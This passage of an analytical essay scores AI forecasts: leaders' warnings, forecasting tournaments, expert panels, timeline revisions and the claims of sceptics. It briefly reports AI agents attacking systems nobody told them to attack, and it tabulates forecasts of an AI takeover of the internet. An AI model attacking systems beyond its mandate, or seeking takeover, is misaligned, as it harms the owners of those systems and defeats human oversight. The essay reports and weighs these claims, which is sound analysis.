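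At the other extreme, Yann LeCun still doesn't expect AI to turn on people. Amodei, who disagrees with him, understands LeCun to believe that a trained model, like a robot vacuum cleaner, has no source of dangerous impulses. If this is accurate, the agents that attacked systems nobody had told them to attack are evidence against LeCun's view, though they don't show that AI is likely to cause extinction.

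Altman and Musk both supported Amodei's September call within hours. An Anthropic employee had resigned days earlier, saying that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Leaders can offer this kind of support without their companies giving anything up, as Musk's signature on the 2023 pause letter showed.

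### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks that Amodei means what he says but that his worry "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public" and that every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares.

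Karpf's best point is that evaluators whom an AI company invites in lack the power of bank supervisors, who can work inside banks because the government sends them and can impose large fines. If the company pays the evaluators well, they depend on it, and if it doesn't, they will soon apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

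Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In September Amodei had already asked governments to require other companies to admit evaluators, and in November he proposed writing that requirement into law. But a law wouldn't by itself settle who pays the evaluators, which is what Karpf's comparison is about.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, responded to Amodei by telling the companies to go ahead, since "you guys are the frontier", and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, likewise said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that the industry's warnings met "political intransigence" in Washington, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate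 AI*, reports a chilly reception for the November plan too.

Sacks is right that any company can slow its own work. Amodei replies that slowing alone would only let someone less careful take the lead, and that competitors who agree to slow down together without government support may break the law. His legal concern is legitimate, because antitrust law does restrict such agreements. But Anthropic could do more alone than it has. Amodei suggests a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes such a wait on itself, but it lasts 14 days, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh.

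In October Sacks attacked a draft safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his objection that the bill covers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and so would "eventually" apply to startups as well as large companies. That's a reasonable complaint, since computing gets cheaper every year, but Congress could fix the problem by raising the threshold. The complaint also doesn't fit Anthropic's record very well, because the company supported safety laws in California and New York that burden Anthropic itself but exempt firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

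Self-interest is an even weaker explanation for the other warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has no AI product to sell. Christiano sits on OpenAI's nonprofit board and is asking OpenAI to stop work that its business depends on. Even if every warning from Anthropic helped its share price, the agents did attack those systems.

### Which warnings can be scored by 2030?

| Speaker | When | Claim | Deadline | Can it be scored? |
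|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market traders | July 2025 | 34% chance of an AI-caused incident costing $1 billion | End of 2026 | Yes |
| Amodei | September 2026 | AI agents "could be capable" of taking over the internet | September 2027 | Only by testing models |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Takeover, nearer 10% than 1% | November 2027 | Yes, but one year proves little |
| Christiano | November 2026 | About a 1/3 chance of superintelligence | November 2027 | Yes, if nobody slows down |
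| Anthony Aguirre | 2025 | "A year or two left to decide" whether machines replace us | 2027 | No |
| Geoffrey Irving | June 2026 | Superintelligence could arrive in two to three years | June 2029 | Barely |
| Christiano | November 2026 | "High risk" of takeover | November 2029 | Partly, because "high" has no number |
| David Krueger | 2025 | "The real AI" in about five years | 2030 | Partly |
| Market traders | July 2025 | 71% chance of the $1 billion incident | End of 2030 | Yes |

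Irving, a safety researcher, told Reed (2026) that the companies' plans for controlling such systems might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will. Krueger, another AI researcher, expects extinction "probably within a few years" of the real AI's arrival, so that part of his forecast falls after 2030. The researcher Max Harms's best guess in 2025 was that everyone would be effectively dead in six years, which also falls after 2030.

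Christiano's forecast of superintelligence will be the most useful one to check. He gave it a one in three chance of arriving by November 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, his forecast will get a respectable Brier score of 0.11, but he and everyone who agreed with him about the pace should push back their dates. He made the forecast on the condition that the companies don't slow down, so it won't count if they do.

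Amodei's warning about the internet will be harder to judge, because a group of agents could have the ability and never use it. The evaluators he wants inside the AI companies could test for that ability by September 2027, but the companies would have to let them publish the result.

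## How leaders, sceptics and trained forecasters compare when scored

Few of the AI leaders' warnings will ever get a Brier score, but several hundred other people have made forecasts about AI under rules agreed beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the largest such contest, a tournament the institute held in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. It had 169 participants and 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some participants were superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments, and the others were specialists in fields such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

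Of the 38 questions that have resolved, those about AI surprised both groups. Language models did far better than expected on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given these four outcomes a 9.7% chance, and specialists 24.6%. Scored as yes-or-no questions, the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for specialists, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

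Yet superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Superforecasters expected less change than specialists did, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology. For example, they predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while specialists predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

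Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat the formula that extended the trend.

### A bet on the Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano had disagreed about the same gold medal in November 2021. Under the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, an AI built before the contest had to win gold within the usual time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025.

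| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Specialists in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% | 0.71 at most |

Yudkowsky won, though he too had thought a gold medal was unlikely. His probability was twice Christiano's, so an observer who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky at most twice as much as Christiano on this question. Christiano pointed out that neither of them had thought about it very carefully, which is a good reason to adjust less.

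Christiano also did what few forecasters do and wrote down in advance how losing would change his other beliefs. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff in AI abilities from 30% to 50%.

Luck played a part in the result. Christiano had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years, and in 2025 the systems from Google and OpenAI solved the other five but not that one. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. If the fifth problem had been slightly harder, Christiano might have won the bet.

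### Far apart on extinction

The median specialist in the tournament also gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups disagreed most about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants could earn money for persuading each other, but after four months of discussion neither group had changed the other's forecasts much.

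The organizers had hoped to use accuracy on short-run questions to judge whom to trust on long-run ones. So far they haven't been able to, because the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks were all close to zero.

The specialists did better on the AI questions, so their fears about AI deserve a little more weight. But the four AI results all came from the same rapid improvement in models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. And people who correctly predict how capable AI will become may still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

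The specialists were also an unusual group. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about extinction. Half the specialists dropped out, and the ones who stayed may have been those who took the subject most seriously.

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and specialists at 9%.

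### The panel since 2025

In the summer of 2025 the institute began surveying a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists and people from AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

The experts soon repeated the error of 2022. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a test of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed. A reader noted that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 got five right, and that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. Even so, the 2030 forecast was far too low, since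 GPT-5.2 matched it within weeks.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to finish with 80% reliability, measured by the time it takes a human expert. The best model at the time could finish tasks of an hour and a half, and experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

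Superforecasters on the panel have revised their views more than experts have. On a ten-point scale of how important AI will be by 2040, superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier raised their ratings by an average of 0.39 points, and experts by 0.20. But their median dates for general AI were still remote, at 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. The survey ended in May 2026, months before the autumn's results in mathematics.

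Those dates come from a question that asked when most panelists will agree that such AI exists, so the answer depends partly on how stubborn the panelists are. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the institute made a related mistake with another of the panel's questions, by reporting beliefs about the panel as if they were beliefs about AI. The institute corrected the wording but said its main findings stood.

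The old gap between superforecasters and experts on AI's dangers has partly reversed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the public 35%. Such an event would be a much smaller disaster than extinction, and the participants aren't the same as in 2022, so the results don't show that superforecasters now fear extinction more than experts do.

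The experts also put the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 at 10% if AI advances rapidly before 2030 and 2% if it advances slowly. If they have again underestimated how fast AI advances, then by their own reasoning they have also underestimated the danger.

### How the optimists did in 2025

Respondents to a survey by the website AI Digest were far more bullish. Epoch AI analyzed 421 respondents' forecasts for the end of 2025. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction.

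| What they forecast | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
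| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts were good on the tests of ability, but the timing of the survey helped. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that this was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. So even this group had underestimated progress in mathematics before they saw o3's result.

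They did worse at predicting how OpenAI would rate its models' dangers. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for hacking risk, 65% for the risk from models acting on their own, and 30% for the risk of helping someone make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as giving each a 50% chance. Most had doubted that a model could give real help to a beginner.

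Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Forecasters who mark their own work

The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, which is 48% right, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

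The forecasters grade themselves, so their partial hits deserve some suspicion. The latest batch had only two hits, with five partial hits and three misses. A success rate near 50% is reasonable given that many of the predictions were of unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular merger. We can't judge calibration from these figures, because the predictions come without probabilities.

Most of the misses were predictions that came true later than forecast. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but it took longer. The report counts that as a miss, whereas many of the people Tetlock studied would have said they were nearly right.

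Taylor collects other people's predictions instead. She graded 11 about 2025 and found one correct, one partly correct and nine false or probably false. Eight of the nine overestimated AI. The ninth was her own 2023 prediction that a model would still fail at some small word puzzle that people find easy.

Her results seem to contradict the panel's, but she warns of a selection effect, because people who make striking predictions about the next year mostly expect AI to be impressive. One commentator she graded expected a model to score 75% on the test Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best model got 37.2%. Her list is good evidence about the bold predictions that circulate online, but not about forecasters in general.

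### Sceptics and the mathematics of autumn 2026

Gary Marcus's forecast about his list of hard tasks is the only correct prediction on Taylor's list for 2025. It had a test and a date, and most of the optimists on the list were wrong that year. A reader replied that the best model could probably already do the programming task, but one more completed task wouldn't have made the forecast wrong.

Marcus did much worse on mathematics. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, thought world-class AI mathematicians would probably appear within a year. Marcus called this forecast "pure fantasy" (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved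 hundreds of other open problems. Schmidt's forecast was early by a few months. If "pure fantasy" means a 2% chance, Marcus was about as wrong as the superforecasters were on the Olympiad.

Almost everyone else missed it too. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem of that kind in about 2054. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The expert panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. If the September solution holds up, that forecast will get a decent Brier score of 0.16, but mostly because its deadline was so distant, which can hide a large error about timing. On Taylor's list, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would do it in 2025. He was apparently wrong by nine months, compared with 28 years for the median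 researcher.

There was little warning even that summer. In June, the best model got six or seven of ten research-level problems basically right, which *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported as a poor grade. On Metaculus, the median forecast from seventeen forecasters for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), open since October 2024, was December 2035. That question is stricter, though, because the AI has to work independently and a journal has to publish the proof.

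Yann LeCun's claims about language models have held up worse than Marcus's. In January 2022 he said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly answer questions about situations like this. LeCun could argue that a correct answer doesn't show understanding, but he would then need to propose another test for it.

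In 2023 LeCun argued that a language model's chance of staying correct shrinks exponentially as its answer gets longer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so if each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 10,000, an argument of 100,000 tokens would come out right about once in 22,000 attempts. The formula is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never goes back to fix one. Today's models do go back, and they can check and discard whole attempts, which makes long proofs possible. LeCun was right that writing one token after another without checking wouldn't be enough, but wrong to think that language models couldn't learn to check.

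Another sceptic, the forecaster Robert de Neufville, also changed his mind in public. In 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In August 2026 he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that they were now close. He works with a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in saying so, but recent results support him. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points.

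*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes a separate claim by the Forecasting Research Institute that several models now match superforecasters, because the institute compares new models with human forecasts from 2024. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect Wilson's comparison. The economist Tyler Cowen's prediction that AI would take one or two years to match the best human forecasters was much closer than the statistician Nate Silver's prediction of 10 to 15 years. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports both predictions.

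### Changing dates in public

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, first became known for *What 2026 Looks Like*, an August 2021 essay that described AI's future year by year. More than a year before ChatGPT, he foresaw popular chatbots, training runs costing over $100 million and American limits on chip exports. He also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into hostile territories far more than it has. The essay gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it, but few people in 2021 predicted the next five years as accurately.

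Since then, he and his colleagues have published numerical forecasts and revised them often. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, their rough median for an AI that could replace a company's best programmers was 2028. They moved their dates later over that year, then earlier again in 2026.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | AI worth more to a company than all its software engineers | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
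| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AI worth more than all its human researchers | About the end of 2028 | Later |
| November 2026 | The same | 2027 | 2027 |

They explained each change. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, said that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. They now thought that the length of task AI could do was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner and were "doubling down" on that prediction. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their dates only slightly but added new methods because they thought their old one had huge weaknesses.

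The November change was the largest. METR, a group that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then. They acknowledged this and listed possible reasons their model had failed.

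But METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If it is near 1.3, there is much less to explain and less reason to move the date. The forecasters also want AI companies to pause, and short timelines help their campaign, so readers might suspect bias. One piece of evidence against this is that they lengthened their timelines in 2025, even though doing so didn't help the campaign.

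Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind on November 13, 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. One of his main reasons is how fast AI has advanced in mathematics.

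All of these people told readers their old forecast, their new one and the evidence that emerged between the two. Altman did some of this when he admitted in 2026 that he had expected faster disruption, but he gave no number before or after. Amodei gave reasons when he called for slower development, but readers still don't know whether he believes his 2025 unemployment figures. Executives' forecasts are vague, and less useful as a result, because executives have more to lose from publishing a probability that customers, regulators and investors would all use.

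Kokotajlo's public revisions don't show that his forecasts are right. None of his dates in the table has passed, and he was too confident at some point, since he moved from 2028 to 2029 and then to 2027 within two years.

### Did outsiders underestimate AI, and insiders its obstacles?

Altman says he has been right about technology and wrong about the economy, which suggests a general pattern: outsiders underestimate what AI will be able to do, and insiders overestimate how soon people will use it and feel the effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compares AI to a battery because its abilities build up quickly and the economy draws on them slowly.

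The first half has held up fairly well since 2022. The tournament forecasters, the panel and the researchers who gave a date of 2054 all underestimated progress. Participants in an earlier contest with cash prizes, which Open Philanthropy analyzed, also underestimated progress on benchmarks. Todd thinks he went wrong because he expected the fast trend of 2024 to slow halfway to the old one, and because he misread how scores rise. A jump from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a very low score can become a high one quickly.

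Not every forecast underestimated AI progress. In 2016, 352 AI researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, and six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that as a group they had been "just right". Both the AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* overestimated how well AI would do on a test of fixing software bugs. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%.

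The second half of the pattern treats adoption and impact as the same thing, and it is wrong about adoption as measured by revenue. The AI Digest respondents, who were among the most bullish people on AI, expected about half the revenue that AI companies had by the end of 2025. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* predicted a rate of only $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Most of the panel also expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

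The optimists did badly at predicting AI's economic impact. Todd and most of the forecasters he compares himself with correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, while Altman expected one soon after GPT-4. AI has changed the number of jobs more slowly than some insiders expected, although customers bought it faster than outsiders expected.

Insiders have also overestimated capability. Todd's rule of thumb is that when the head of an AI company says something will happen in six months, it takes six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code just fits, since AI's share of Anthropic's merged code took 14 to 18 months to reach 90%. Musk's December 2015 promise of completely autonomous cars within two years doesn't fit, because by the same rule they should have arrived by the end of 2021 and they hadn't.
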